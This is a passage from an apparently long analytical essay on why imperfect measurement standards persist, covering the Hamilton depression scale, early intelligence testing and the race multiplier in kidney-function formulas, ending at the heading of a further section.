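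Prestige had little to do with the success of Hamilton's depression scale. Hamilton recalled in 1982 that it had met "a tremendous wave of apathy" and that only one journal would take it. Britain's Medical Research Council ran a major trial of depression treatments in 1964 and 1965, and although Hamilton had a leading role in it, the council used its own 15-symptom scale. That scale had a far more eminent sponsor than Hamilton's, but after some years researchers dropped it as his took over.

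Hamilton's scale spread through drug trials. In 1962 psychiatrists in Melbourne used it to compare two early antidepressants, amitriptyline and imipramine, and found it quick and simple. Most later researchers reported only the total score. The scale also suited the drugs, which tended to calm patients and help them sleep, because it gave points for anxiety and had three items for insomnia. Hamilton called its fit with imipramine a happy coincidence. Some critics' suspicion that he built it for the drug companies seems doubtful, because he had developed it partly on patients at a Yorkshire hospital, and 16 of the 20 patients whose case histories he and a colleague published in 1959 had received electroconvulsive therapy.

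Agreement with an older standard helped new measures gain trust at the start. Hamilton distrusted psychiatrists' overall impressions of their patients and wanted to replace them with something more exact. Yet his colleagues came to trust his scale largely because its scores fell when their overall impression was that a patient had improved. Early users of the thermometer similarly trusted it because it agreed with how warm things felt.

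In 1967 researchers in Florida compared Hamilton's scale with the American psychiatrist Aaron Beck's questionnaire, which patients fill in themselves, and found a correlation of about 0.75. This correlation alone does not show how well either instrument measures depression. It would arise if both correlated 0.87 with depression and had unrelated errors, but also if both correlated only 0.6 with depression and their errors correlated 0.61 with each other.

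The scale had many rivals for its first twenty years, and in 1979 researchers still usually reported it alongside others. The US National Institute of Mental Health helped it spread by using it in a programme for testing new drugs. By the time the World Health Organization and the drug regulators endorsed it in the 1980s, it was already widely used and researchers were evaluating other scales against it.

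Williams (2001), in *Standardizing the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale*, called the scale the most widely used measure of depression severity in the world, but noted that it had many versions and that authors rarely made clear which one they had used. When other researchers asked authors for copies of the scale they had used, only 4 of the 51 who answered had used a version that matched a published one. The main benefit of a common standard is that people can compare results, and these results were less comparable than people supposed.

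### The call to retire it

In a 2004 review in the American Journal of Psychiatry, a team led by the psychologist Michael Bagby examined 70 studies of the 17-item version and concluded that the field should give it up. The total score was mostly reliable, but many of the items were not. In one study the overall agreement between raters was 0.92, yet the trained raters disagreed with the psychiatrists about loss of energy every time.

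Some items also mix different symptoms. The guilt item gives 1 point for self-reproach, 3 for believing that the illness is a punishment and 4 for hearing accusing voices. A patient who hears voices may be more ill without feeling more guilty. Constant weeping can add 3 or 4 points, but constant tiredness can add no more than 2. Patients get points for lacking insight into their illness but none for feeling worthless or being unable to concentrate, although both are symptoms of depression in the DSM, the diagnostic manual of the American Psychiatric Association.

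A total score makes most sense if the items all reflect one underlying thing. Researchers can test this by looking for groups of items whose scores move together. The number of groups they found ranged from two to eight across 17 samples.

The scale did well on convergent validity. Its correlations with nearly all the other instruments reached the 0.50 that Bagby's team required. One exception was the depression section of a standard interview based on the DSM. We would expect this pattern if the scales shared errors, but we would also expect some disagreement between a severity scale and a diagnostic interview because they serve different purposes.

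Carroll called the review a "premature obituary" in *Why the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale Endures*, one of several letters the journal printed in response. He argued that Hamilton wanted to record how much the illness burdened a patient, and that this is why the scale covers so many symptoms, including some that aren't specific to depression. In his view, the mismatch with the DSM was irrelevant to that aim, and the DSM's definition was only a convention with no theory behind it. Carroll also denied that any rival performed better, describing the scale as the worst ever developed, "except for all the others". He wrote that the claim that the 1979 Montgomery-Åsberg scale was more sensitive to change rested on 35 patients, and that a large meta-analysis of his own had put Hamilton's slightly ahead.

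Bech and colleagues, writing under the same heading for the Depression Rating Scale Standardization Team, conceded that the scale was "less than ideal" for outpatients. The team's members came from universities, clinics, drug companies and government. They had produced a clearer version with the same 17 items but fixed interview questions and scoring rules, and had aimed to keep it acceptable to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They were also starting work on a new scale. Users admitted the scale's faults but kept using it, which is close to what we would expect if switching costs were keeping it in use.

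Hsieh and Hsieh found the review persuasive but thought it too lenient on one point. The team had accepted an internal reliability of 0.70, which is enough for comparing groups of patients, but Hsieh and Hsieh recommended 0.90 for following a single patient. Bagby answered in *Dr. Bagby and Colleagues Reply* that only two of 13 studies would have met the higher standard.

Bagby disagreed with Carroll about what the scale was for. If it measures the severity of depression, it should include the symptoms that help measure severity and leave out the rest. Judging how severe an illness is requires considering what the illness consists of. Bagby also pointed out that several researchers had made shorter versions from the items that seemed to measure a single thing, and that these detected change better than all 17 items together. By one estimate, a trial using such a version could have a third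 fewer patients and still be as likely to detect an effect.

Carroll's joke about the worst scale therefore holds only if we compare whole scales by different authors. His stronger point is that an abridged version leaves out things that matter to patients. The disagreement was about purpose, so more data could not settle it.

### Whether the flaws mattered in drug trials

Bagby's team had warned that a new drug might look useless because the scale did not detect its effect. Carroll said the warning had no foundation. The question matters because about half of all trials of effective antidepressants fail, according to the FDA's draft guidance for drug companies, *Major Depressive Disorder* (2018).

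The Hamilton Depression Rating Scale has items for sleep, digestion and sexual function, all of which antidepressants often disturb, so a clinician may record a side effect as a symptom of depression. Østergaard (2023), in *Is the total score of the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale affected*, describes a test of this on the individual records of 4,647 patients. They came from all the company-sponsored trials that had used the 17-item version to compare the antidepressant duloxetine with a placebo, another type of antidepressant or both.

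Patients with worse sexual side effects scored higher on the sexual item, and the same was true for sleep and the physical signs of anxiety. Patients with digestive side effects scored higher in every area the team examined. Worse side effects were also associated with a worse 17-item total, with a coefficient of 0.32 (standard error 0.074). The coefficient was 0.035 for a six-item version limited to core symptoms, smaller than its standard error of 0.043, and 0.007 for the low mood item alone.

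The six-item total did not show the link between side effects and poor recovery. It should have if the link had some other cause, such as people who are still depressed complaining more about everything. Østergaard concludes that the full scale probably makes antidepressants look less effective than they are. Someone who shares Carroll's view could answer that a patient who can't sleep because of a drug is worse off. That is fair if the aim is to record how the patient is doing overall, but most people read these trial results as evidence about depression.

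In *Efficacy of new-generation antidepressants assessed with the Montgomery-Asberg Depression Rating Scale*, Hengartner, Jakobsen and colleagues (2020) compared Hamilton's scale with a rival that doctors regard as better, using a large public collection of placebo-controlled trials. They calculated effect sizes, which express the difference between drug and placebo as a fraction of the normal spread in patients' scores.

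| | Hamilton, 17 items | Montgomery-Åsberg |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 109 | 28 |
| Patients | 32,399 | 11,705 |
| Effect size (95% interval) | 0.27 (0.23 to 0.30) | 0.30 (0.22 to 0.38) |
| Drug minus placebo, in points | 2.07 out of 52 | 2.99 out of 60 |

The difference of 0.03 was not statistically significant, and Hengartner and colleagues concluded that Hamilton's scale had not hidden a larger benefit. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because the two scales were used in different trials, which also differed in date, size and dropout rate. When the team adjusted for these differences, the gap grew to 0.07, with a p-value of 0.06. They called this very small, but it is about a quarter of the whole effect. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the effect size, so a trial would need 19% fewer patients if the effect size rose from 0.27 to 0.30, and 37% fewer if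 it rose to 0.34.

The comparison also has the same weakness as the worked example. Østergaard reports that the Montgomery-Åsberg scale underestimates the effect of antidepressants too, though by less. If two scales err in the same direction, their agreement can't show that either is right.

The short versions of Hamilton's scale give larger drug effects. Hengartner and colleagues cite a comprehensive analysis that put the effect at 0.35 for the six core items and 0.40 for low mood alone, against 0.27 for the full scale. They are sceptical of both short versions. They think supporters of the six-item version have reported its results selectively, and they point out that nobody has validated the mood item as a measure by itself. A scale can also show a larger effect because it leaves out symptoms the drug doesn't help, and patients rate fatigue and loss of interest as more important than low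 mood.

A more responsive measure could let researchers run a trial with far fewer patients, but it probably wouldn't change the conclusion about whether the average patient notices a benefit. Hengartner and colleagues put the smallest difference that matters to patients at about 4 points on Hamilton's scale, and the smallest that clinicians notice at 7. If the true difference between drug and placebo were 50% larger than the 2.07 points found in the trials, it would still be only about 3 points.

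### Why the six items have not replaced the seventeen

The six-item total is a different measure drawn from the same 17 items. A clinician who has rated them all can calculate it in seconds, without retraining or a new interview, and can do the same for old trials that kept the individual ratings. Using it would give drug companies larger measured effects and let them run smaller trials. They often report the core items as supporting evidence, but the main result is still usually the total on Hamilton's scale or Montgomery and Åsberg's.

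The most likely reason is regulation. The FDA guidance names the scales that the agency has accepted as the main outcome in late-stage trials: Hamilton's ("typically the 17-item version"), the Montgomery-Åsberg scale and one for children. Other outcomes may be acceptable, but a company that wants to use a new one should ask for advice before it starts. The guidance is still a draft and isn't binding, but a company about to spend years on a trial has good reason to choose a scale from the list. Companies have also worried that leaving out Hamilton's scale would look like a lack of confidence in the drug.

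The evidence favours switching cost as the reason companies have kept Hamilton's scale, since they can be certain a regulator will accept it. There is also some support for "good enough", because the best-known rival improves on the scale so little. The evidence counts against prestige, and mostly against interests, since the scale probably understates what the companies' products do. The bias in validation explains less here than it does for Thompson's questionnaires, because researchers did build rivals to Hamilton's scale and the FDA accepts one of them. The bias may help to explain why those rivals resemble it.

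Bech and colleagues had expected the scale to stay in trials for "at least a few more years", and the 2018 guidance lists it first.

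## How mass testing fixed the early intelligence tests in place

Hamilton's depression scale took about twenty years to become a standard. Intelligence tests spread from a few Paris schools to 1.7 million American soldiers in thirteen years. Americans soon used them for purposes their inventor had ruled out.

In 1904 France's education minister set up a commission on children who could not keep up in ordinary classes. Doctors usually made the diagnosis, and their criteria were vague. One system distinguished two grades of disability by whether the child's attention was "fugitive" or "fleeting", as Clauser, Clauser and Clauser report in *The History of Educational Measurement* (2025). The psychologist Alfred Binet, who sat on the commission, and his assistant Théodore Simon published an alternative in 1905, a series of 30 short tests in order of difficulty. The examiner moved a lit match to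 see whether the child's eyes followed it, offered a piece of chocolate and a similar piece of wood, and, in one of the hardest tests, asked how weariness differs from sadness. Binet and Simon kept the tests that separated older children from younger ones, though they often had only 8 to 15 children of each age.

In *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals* (1905), Binet wrote that the scale recorded only a child's present state. He offered no prognosis and did not try to say whether a disability was inborn. He also wrote that intelligence could not be measured like a length, since the scale only ranked children. But he added that for practical needs this ranking was "equivalent to a measure", and that he wanted to assess the child's "natural intelligence" apart from schooling. The 1905 text thus gave some encouragement to the Americans who later treated the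 score as a quantity of inborn ability. By 1911 Binet and Simon had removed tests that depended too much on schooling, and they suspected that children from richer homes scored higher because of their circumstances.

### Goddard, Terman and the Army

An earlier kind of mental test had failed despite an eminent sponsor. James McKeen Cattell, who had studied in the leading German laboratory and knew the British scientist Francis Galton, began testing new students at Columbia in 1894. In 1901 Clark Wissler found that scores on the different tests were barely correlated, and Cattell's programme ended.

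Henry Goddard, who ran the laboratory at a New Jersey institution for children with intellectual disabilities, brought Binet's scale to the United States. He found it on a European tour in 1908 and translated it. He trusted it because its results agreed with the impressions of staff who knew the children. In 1910 he persuaded the main American association in the field to adopt it, and by 1913 he was trying it on immigrants at Ellis Island.

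Lewis Terman of Stanford University published his revision, the Stanford-Binet, in 1916. At least four other English versions already existed. Terman had tested about 1,000 children, extended the scale and changed much of the scoring. His version also popularised the intelligence quotient, or IQ, which was a child's mental age divided by actual age and multiplied by 100. A ten-year-old who did as well as the average eight-year-old had an IQ of 80.

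All these tests required an examiner to sit with one person at a time. When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, Robert Yerkes, president of the American Psychological Association, offered the Army help from psychologists in examining recruits. Within weeks, his committee, which included Goddard and Terman, had a test that could be given to groups. They modelled it on an unpublished test by Terman's student Arthur Otis and mostly used multiple-choice questions.

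The Army Alpha was for men who could read English, and the pictorial Beta was for those who could not. Official ASVAB's *Army Alpha*, a page about the US military's testing history, gives some of the Alpha questions. Recruits had to continue the series 18, 14, 17, 13, 16, 12, and to unscramble "happy is man sick always a" and say whether the sentence was true. They also had to say whether denim was a dance, a food, a fabric or a drink, and knowing the answer depended on having lived among people who wore it.

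By the end of the war, examiners had tested 1,726,966 men and converted each man's points into a letter grade, with A the highest. They recommended about 8,000 men for discharge, and the Army sent another 19,000 to labour and noncombat battalions, according to Behavioral Scientist's *Psychologists Go to War*. These two groups made up about 1.6% of those tested. Historians disagree about how much the grades affected the rest. *Testing in American Schools*, a 1992 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes the grades as a basis for job assignments, while Clauser and colleagues note that several writers doubt this.

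Alpha scores correlated with officers' ratings of their men in the low 0.60s, and Beta scores in the 0.50s. The ratings were rough, and it is hard to know how much of the agreement came from schooling or fluency in English. The Army was not convinced and stopped testing in peacetime.

The programme mattered more to psychologists than to the Army. About 120 officers, 300 enlisted men and 500 clerks had worked on it, and the Society for Military Psychology's *From the US Military to American Prisons* describes a school for examiners at Fort Oglethorpe in Georgia. The work gave these people experience of mass testing and a huge collection of data. Otis joined the World Book Company, which published his group test in 1920 and had issued nearly half a million tests by that autumn. Terman became head of Stanford's psychology department in 1922. By then publishers were selling more than 40 group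 intelligence tests, and over 3 million pupils took one in the 1922–23 school year.

School administrators had their own reasons to want tests. Average daily attendance at public schools had nearly doubled between 1890 and 1917, and in New York almost half of all pupils in 1922 were older than normal for their grade. A group test could sort hundreds of children in an hour. Oakland, California, tested 6,500 children in 1917 and 1918, before the Army's results were out, and later sorted pupils into separate tracks. *Testing in American Schools* concludes that schools would have wanted tests even without the Army's example. That example probably sped the spread of tests, and it let administrators adopt group tests without asking why the Army had given them up.

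### Lippmann and Terman

Criticism reached the general public late. The educationist William Bagley attacked the tests in academic journals early in 1922, but the best-known critic was the journalist Walter Lippmann, whose six articles appeared in the New Republic that October and November.

The Army psychologists had converted recruits' test scores to mental ages and put the average white recruit at about 13 years, and popular writers concluded that the country was too stupid for democracy. In *The Mental Age of Americans* (1922), Lippmann compared this to writing that "the average mile was three quarters of a mile long". A mental age of fourteen only means doing as well as the average fourteen-year-old in the group used to set the standard. If the average adult does no better, the likely explanations are that scores stop rising at about fourteen, that adults are out of practice, or that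 the children in the comparison group were unusually able.

Lippmann also thought the Army's choice of time limits had determined how many men got an A. His deepest objection, which he made in *The Future for the Tests* (1922), was that the testers claimed to measure what children were born with but saw no child before the age of four. He accepted that the tests predicted school marks fairly well, and that a school that had to sort pupils would do it better with them.

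Terman's reply, *The Great Conspiracy* (1922), is mostly mockery but contains some evidence. Recruits had scored below average fourteen-year-old schoolchildren on every test the Army used, so the result did not depend on the Stanford-Binet. Terman said some thought that, if the result was accepted, the "Fourteen-Year" tests should simply be renamed "Average Adult". This comes close to conceding the point about the mile. He also reported a correlation of 0.965 between 510 men's scores on normal time and on double time, which means the men ranked in almost the same order either way. The correlation does not show how many would have passed the mark for an A with more time, although the Army's report also said that few would have changed grade much.

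To answer the charge that scores were partly chance, Terman cited repeat tests, whose correlations were nearly always above 0.80. This is good evidence of reliability, at least for comparing groups, but one child's score can still vary widely. On a modern scale with a standard deviation (the spread of scores) of 15 points, a reliability of 0.80 means that a child whose results would average 75 over many testings will score between about 62 and 88 on 95% of occasions. The correlations also don't show whether scores reflect heredity, because a test of vocabulary picked up at home could be just as reliable. Terman wrote that all testers agreed the scores reflected "native ability plus other things", with the proportions still unsettled, though most believed native ability counted heavily.

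Arnold-Forster's *Democracy and Expertise in the Lippmann-Terman Controversy* finds that Lippmann made mistakes. He wrongly said that the mental ages were based on a sample of 82 children, and he claimed that the Army's tests refuted the Stanford-Binet when they were largely based on it. The philosopher John Dewey still sided with him. Terman told Lippmann that schools did not use the tests to brand children as inferior. Schools carried on as before, and a 1925 government survey found that 90% of elementary schools in large cities grouped pupils by ability and that the use of intelligence tests for this was widespread.

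### Brigham's book and his retraction

Carl Brigham, a Princeton psychologist who had worked on the Army tests, published *A Study of American Intelligence* in 1923. He found that immigrants scored higher the longer they had lived in the United States, and concluded that earlier arrivals had come from better stock. The anthropologist Franz Boas attacked this reasoning, according to JTA's *Digest of Public Opinion on Jewish Matters*. The simpler explanation is that people who had spent twenty years in the country knew more English and were more familiar with American goods such as denim.

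In 1924 Congress cut immigration from southern and eastern Europe, and historians dispute how much the tests influenced the law. Leon Kamin and Stephen Jay Gould, both critics of intelligence testing, thought they mattered a good deal. *Testing in American Schools* says more cautiously that the eugenicists' reading of the Army data contributed to the debate. But Mark Snyderman and Richard Herrnstein searched the Congressional record in 1983 and found very little mention of the tests. Clauser and colleagues also see little evidence that psychologists' testimony was important, because the restrictions were already popular. The dates support the sceptics, since Congress had imposed its first national quotas in 1921, two years before Brigham's book. The tests made restriction look scientific, but Congress would probably have passed the law without them.

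The book impressed the College Board, which ran entrance examinations for selective colleges. The Board hired Brigham in 1925 to develop an intelligence test for applicants, as the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Inventing the SAT* describes, and about 8,000 candidates took the first Scholastic Aptitude Test (SAT) in 1926. Saretzky (1982), in *Carl Campbell Brigham, The Native Intelligence Hypothesis, and the Scholastic Aptitude Test*, finds that Brigham already doubted by then that the test measured intelligence. Saretzky also doubts that the College Board meant the test as a tool of discrimination, since elite colleges had quotas for that.

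In 1930 Brigham retracted his conclusions about immigrants. He had come to think that the parts of the Army tests measured different things, so adding up their scores made no sense, and that nobody could fairly compare people who had grown up speaking different languages. The Daily Beast's *The Racist Origins of the SAT* quotes him as writing that his earlier study "with its entire hypothetical superstructure of racial differences collapses completely".

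Colleges kept using the SAT, and schools kept buying group intelligence tests, even after Brigham, one of the founders of testing, made his public retraction. This suggests that the tests did not depend on respect for their founders. A college that wanted to compare applicants from hundreds of schools did not need Brigham's theory of race, or any theory about what the score meant.

### Burt and selection at eleven

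In Britain the most influential figure was Cyril Burt. The London County Council appointed him as its psychologist in 1913, and he later held the chair of psychology at University College London. Burt advised the government committee whose 1938 report recommended separate kinds of secondary school for different kinds of pupil. The committee accepted that tests could predict, fairly early in childhood, how far a child's intellect would develop. After the Education Act of 1944 made secondary schooling free, most local authorities chose pupils for the academic grammar schools by an examination at eleven, the "eleven-plus", usually with papers in English, arithmetic and intelligence.

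Burt's standing clearly influenced that advice, though it was one influence among many. Grammar schools had awarded free places by examination since 1907. Many authorities bought their intelligence tests from Godfrey Thomson in Edinburgh, who had started making them in 1921 to find able children in Northumberland's country schools. Thomson disputed the theory of a single general intelligence that Burt defended, but this did not affect sales.

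Burt is now best known for his studies of identical twins who grew up apart. If such twins have similar IQs, the similarity must come largely from their genes, unless their homes were also similar. He reported 15 pairs in 1943, 21 in 1955 and 53 in 1966. In *The Science and Politics of IQ* (1974), Kamin pointed out that the correlation between these twins' scores on one group test was 0.771 in Burt's 1955, 1958 and 1966 papers. For identical twins who grew up together, it was 0.944 in all three. The chance that adding 32 pairs would leave the correlation for the first 21 unchanged to three decimal places is under 1%.

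In 1976 the journalist Oliver Gillie reported that he could not trace two of Burt's co-authors, and in 1979 Burt's official biographer, Leslie Hearnshaw, concluded that Burt had invented data. Robert Joynson (1989) and Ronald Fletcher (1991) defended Burt, arguing that in old age he had carelessly copied figures from earlier tables, that records had been destroyed in the war, and that the missing co-authors may have existed. Carelessness could explain a repeated number, but it does not make the data reliable. A collection of essays that Nicholas Mackintosh edited in 1995 leaned towards the view that Burt had committed fraud. Later studies of separated twins, such as one in Minnesota, found correlations not far from Burt's.

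The twin data cannot have produced the eleven-plus, because most of them were published more than ten years after the 1944 Act. Their exposure did not end it either. A 1957 study by the National Foundation for Educational Research had estimated that even good selection procedures put about one child in ten in the wrong kind of school, and many parents resented the result. In 1965 the government asked local authorities to plan for schools without selection, and by 1974, when Kamin's book appeared, most state secondary pupils in England were already in them. The 163 remaining grammar schools still select by test.

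### The case for the tests

The tests' defenders have a good argument that the alternatives were worse. Binet was replacing the judgments of doctors who relied on what parents told them, and Thomson used his tests to find children whom teachers had overlooked. Frederick Kelly, who devised the multiple-choice question in 1915, wrote his dissertation on how unreliable teachers' marks were.

In the Second World War, the US Army Air Forces sent about 1,050 men to pilot training regardless of their scores on its selection tests, which covered knowledge, personality and dexterity as well as reasoning. Most studies can follow only the people who passed, so this experiment gives unusually clean evidence that aptitude tests can predict who will finish training. Two-thirds of the men with the top two grades on a nine-point scale finished, against fewer than 3% of those with the bottom two. High scorers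 had a much smaller advantage, less than two to one, in accidents from pilot error, and researchers could not show that they did better in combat.

Current estimates of how well intelligence tests predict success at school and work are more modest. A 2015 meta-analysis by Bettina Roth and colleagues, covering about 105,000 pupils, found a correlation of 0.54 between test scores and school grades after statistical corrections. For job performance, psychologists long quoted a correlation of 0.51 from a 1998 review. Paul Sackett and colleagues lowered it to 0.31 in 2022, arguing that the earlier figure had been overcorrected for the fact that employers see only the people they hire. In 2024, Sackett's team looked only at studies from this century and found a correlation of about 0.22.

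The last column of the table shows what these figures mean if scores and results both follow a bell curve. A useless test would give 50%.

| Outcome | Correlation with test score | Above-average scorers who get above-average results |
|---|---|---|
| School grades (2015) | 0.54 | 68% |
| Job performance (1998) | 0.51 | 67% |
| Job performance (2022) | 0.31 | 60% |
| Job performance, studies from this century (2024) | 0.22 | 57% |

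Publishers have also kept repairing the tests. James Flynn showed in 1984 that Americans had gained about 14 IQ points between 1932 and 1978, so anyone scored against old standards looked cleverer than they were. Publishers correct for this by periodically testing a new sample and resetting the average to 100. In 1960 the Stanford-Binet dropped Terman's division of mental age by actual age, which also removed the problem of how to score adults. These repairs keep the ranking fair but don't settle what causes the differences. A gain of about 14 points in under fifty years is hard to reconcile with the idea that the tests measure a fixed inborn quantity.

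Proposed replacements for intelligence tests have mostly been weaker. Howard Gardner's 1983 theory of multiple intelligences is popular with teachers but has not produced a test that predicts grades better. In hiring, however, Sackett and colleagues found in 2022 that structured interviews, in which every applicant gets the same job-related questions, correlated more strongly with job performance (0.42) than intelligence tests did. An employer who could afford such interviews but relies on an intelligence test alone is keeping a worse measure, though interviewing thousands of people costs far more than testing them.

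The explanation that fits best is therefore that the tests were good enough for their purpose, in large part because they were cheap. Schools, colleges and employers wanted to rank many people quickly, and the tests did that tolerably well. The difficulty of switching explains less, because users have often changed tests. Psychologists who test adults mostly moved to David Wechsler's scales, which first appeared in 1939. This changed less than it might have, because developers commonly checked whether a new test's scores agreed with those from the Stanford-Binet. Prestige helped at the start, when schools took the Army's testing programme as a recommendation.

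The belief that the score showed a fixed, inherited worth lasted for other reasons. It served the interests of people who already wanted fewer immigrants or thought some children not worth teaching. Lippmann's arguments in 1922 did little to weaken it. It lost most of its public defenders after 1945, when people learned what the Nazis had done in the name of eugenics, but Clauser and colleagues note that testing itself continued.

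## How medical cut-offs became rules for treatment

The eleven-plus used a pass mark to allocate school places, and many medical rules work the same way. A formula turns a blood test result, or a height and weight, into a number, and a cut-off on that number determines whether a patient can start waiting for a kidney or have an insurer pay for a drug.

A formula can describe patients well and still be a poor basis for a treatment cut-off. When a researcher compares thousands of people, errors of a few points in individual estimates largely cancel out. A doctor who is unsure about one patient can order a second test. But under a fixed cut-off, a few points can decide whether someone close to the line is treated. If the formula errs in the same direction for a whole group of people, the cut-off will repeatedly put that group at a disadvantage.

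### A formula for kidney function

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the volume of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute, in millilitres, adjusted to a standard body size. It is about 120 to 130 in healthy young adults, and doctors diagnose chronic kidney disease if it stays below 60 for three months. Measuring it is slow and expensive because a hospital has to put a tracer into the patient's body and time how fast the kidneys remove it. Laboratories usually estimate it instead from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter badly. Creatinine is also higher in people who have more muscle or eat more protein, so the formula for estimating GFR has to allow for differences unrelated to the kidneys.

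The formula that became standard in the United States came from a trial of low-protein diets, the Modification of Diet in Renal Disease study. Its researchers had measured GFR directly in 1,628 kidney patients. *A more accurate method to estimate glomerular filtration rate from serum creatinine* (1999) reports an equation fitted to 1,070 of these patients and tested on the other 558. The equation explained 90.3% of the variation in GFR (on a logarithmic scale), compared with 84.2% for a 1976 formula based on 249 Canadian men.

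The equation included race because Black patients in the trial had a higher GFR than others with the same creatinine level, age and sex. Only 197 of the 1,628 patients were Black. In a later paper on the equation, *Using Standardized Serum Creatinine Values*, Levey, Coresh and colleagues (2006) state that the trial's staff had assigned ethnicity without explicit criteria, "probably by examination of skin color". To explain the difference, the 1999 paper cited studies that found Black people had more muscle on average. In *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware (2023) object that those studies used convenience samples and unvalidated ways of assessing muscle, and that diet or something else could have raised the creatinine levels.

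The 1999 equation used six variables and multiplied a Black patient's result by 1.18. Laboratories mostly adopted a simpler version, which needs only creatinine (in milligrams per decilitre), age, sex and race:

estimated GFR = 175 × creatinine^−1.154 × age^−0.203 × 0.742 (if female) × 1.212 (if Black)

For a man of 50 with a creatinine level of 3.6, the formula gives 18. If he is Black, it multiplies that result by 1.212, which gives 21.8.

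### From the laboratory report to the waiting list

There were good reasons to put the estimate on laboratory reports. Chronic kidney disease has no symptoms until the damage is substantial, and a patient can lose about half of their kidney function and still have a creatinine result in the normal range. In one large Canadian study, first referrals to kidney specialists rose by 68% after laboratories began to report estimated GFR.

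The National Kidney Disease Education Program, a US government body, urged laboratories to report estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) with every creatinine result. According to the College of American Pathologists' *Current Status Of Reporting Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate (eGFR) for Adults* (2011), 3% of surveyed laboratories reported the estimate in 2003, 50% in 2007 and 84% in 2011. Laboratories often did not know a patient's race, so the program's guidance, *Reporting eGFR*, recommended printing two results, one for African Americans and one for everyone else. Laboratories whose software could not print both could add the comment "For African Americans, multiply by 1.212."

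A doctor who read such a report could still use judgement, but that became harder once other rules referred to the number. In the United States, patients not yet on dialysis can start to build up waiting time for a transplant only when their GFR has fallen to 20, and waiting time is one of the most important factors in getting a kidney. The 50-year-old man with an estimate of 18 could start building up waiting time if he was white. If he was Black, the multiplier raised his estimate to 21.8, and he had to wait until his unadjusted estimate fell to 16.5.

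In a study cited by Mohottige and colleagues, Leila Zelnick and colleagues calculated that 1,658 Black patients would have reached an estimate of 20 about 1.9 years sooner without the race term. The study used the 1999 formula's successor, whose smaller multiplier of 1.159 would still have raised an estimate of 18 to 20.9.

### The equation without race

Patients, doctors and medical organisations pressed for a change from about 2019. Black Americans are more than three times as likely as white Americans to develop kidney failure, and the formula made their kidneys look healthier. The multiplier also overestimated kidney function in South Africa and Ghana, where it should have worked if it reflected something common to people of African descent.

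Those who wanted to keep the race multiplier had a serious argument. Underestimating kidney function also does harm, because doctors withhold some drugs, including the diabetes drug metformin, and reduce the dose of some cancer drugs when it is poor. Removing the multiplier might also have kept Black patients out of clinical trials. A task force of the two main American kidney organisations compared 26 approaches over ten months and in 2021 recommended a new equation, which its developers had fitted to the old data without race.

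Inker (2021) tested the candidates on 4,050 people whose GFR had been measured directly, 579 of them Black. The table gives the median error in millilitres per minute and, in the last column, the share of estimates within 30% of the measured value.

| Equation | Black participants | Other participants | Within 30% (Black / other) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the race multiplier | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 85.1% / 89.5% |
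| 2009, multiplier simply removed | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 86.4% / 89.5% |
| 2021, creatinine only | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 87.2% / 86.5% |
| 2021, creatinine and cystatin C | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high | 90.5% / 90.8% |

On these figures, the old equation was no less accurate on average for Black patients than the creatinine equation that replaced it. The old equation overestimated their kidney function, which delayed transplants, while the new one underestimates it. The new equation also widened the gap between the estimates for Black participants and for other people with the same true kidney function. Black participants' estimates used to be about 3 points higher and are now more than 7 points lower.

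Inker defends the new equation by arguing that it averages the observed differences over everybody instead of assigning them by race, which may suit an increasingly diverse population better. By the same paper's projections, the number of Black adults in the United States counted as having chronic kidney disease would rise from 4.6 to 5.2 million, while the number of other adults would fall from 25.2 to 22.0 million. Some of the roughly 3 million people no longer counted may really be ill. Partly for this reason, the European federation of laboratory medicine has kept the 2009 equation and applies it to everyone without the multiplier, as *CYSTATIN C* describes.

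These results leave it unclear how well the new equation works for a Black patient near the transplant line, because only 14 of the 579 Black participants in the test had a measured GFR below 30. The best option in the table also uses a blood test for a protein called cystatin C. For nine years, starting in 2012, there had been an alternative equation that used cystatin C alone, had no race term and was about as accurate as the creatinine equation. But laboratories already measured creatinine in almost every routine blood test, and many were not set up to test for cystatin C.

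### Correcting the waiting times

A new equation did not restore the waiting time that some patients had already lost. According to *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025), the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which runs the American transplant system, banned race-based estimates of kidney function from July 27, 2022. From January 5, 2023, it also required every kidney transplant programme to search its waiting list for Black candidates whom the old equations had delayed and to ask for their waiting time to be backdated.

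According to HealthDay (2026), 21,119 candidates had gained a total of 51,061 years of waiting time by June 2025, with a median gain of 1.7 years. The average gain was 2.4 years, so some people gained far more than the median. The transplant rate among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began and then slowly declined. The rate among other candidates didn't change significantly. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) reports that 7,484 of the candidates with corrected waiting times received a kidney during the study.

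Fewer than one in three Black candidates got a correction. Some may have been ineligible because their kidneys failed before anyone diagnosed the disease, and others may have qualified without anyone finding the proof. Rohan Khazanchi, who led the study, suggested in The Philadelphia Inquirer that some transplant centres had more resources than others to search for test results that could be years old and held by a different health system. A Black veteran is suing the organisation that operates the network over his delayed transplant, and Caulder (2026) reports in *Organ Donor Network Must Face Veteran's Waitlist Bias Suit* that a judge has let the case proceed.

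The formula spread mainly because it was convenient. It turned a cheap test that laboratories already ran into a number doctors could understand, and software could calculate it automatically. Few people examined the claim about muscle for twenty years, perhaps because it came from a respected, government-funded research group. But the statistical difference was more than chance in a sample of 197 patients. When the researchers pooled data on 8,254 people for the 2009 equation, 2,601 of them Black, they still found a gap of 16%.

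Laboratories kept the older formula partly because it was good enough for the results they reported. The newer equation, published in 2009, was more accurate mainly above 60, and most laboratories reported any result in that range simply as "above 60". Only 4% of laboratories had adopted the newer equation by 2011. The College of American Pathologists (2020) found that 45% still used the older formula in 2020, while 31% used the newer one. Prestige does not explain this, because many of the same researchers had published both, and respect for them should have helped the newer equation too.

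### A ratio for populations

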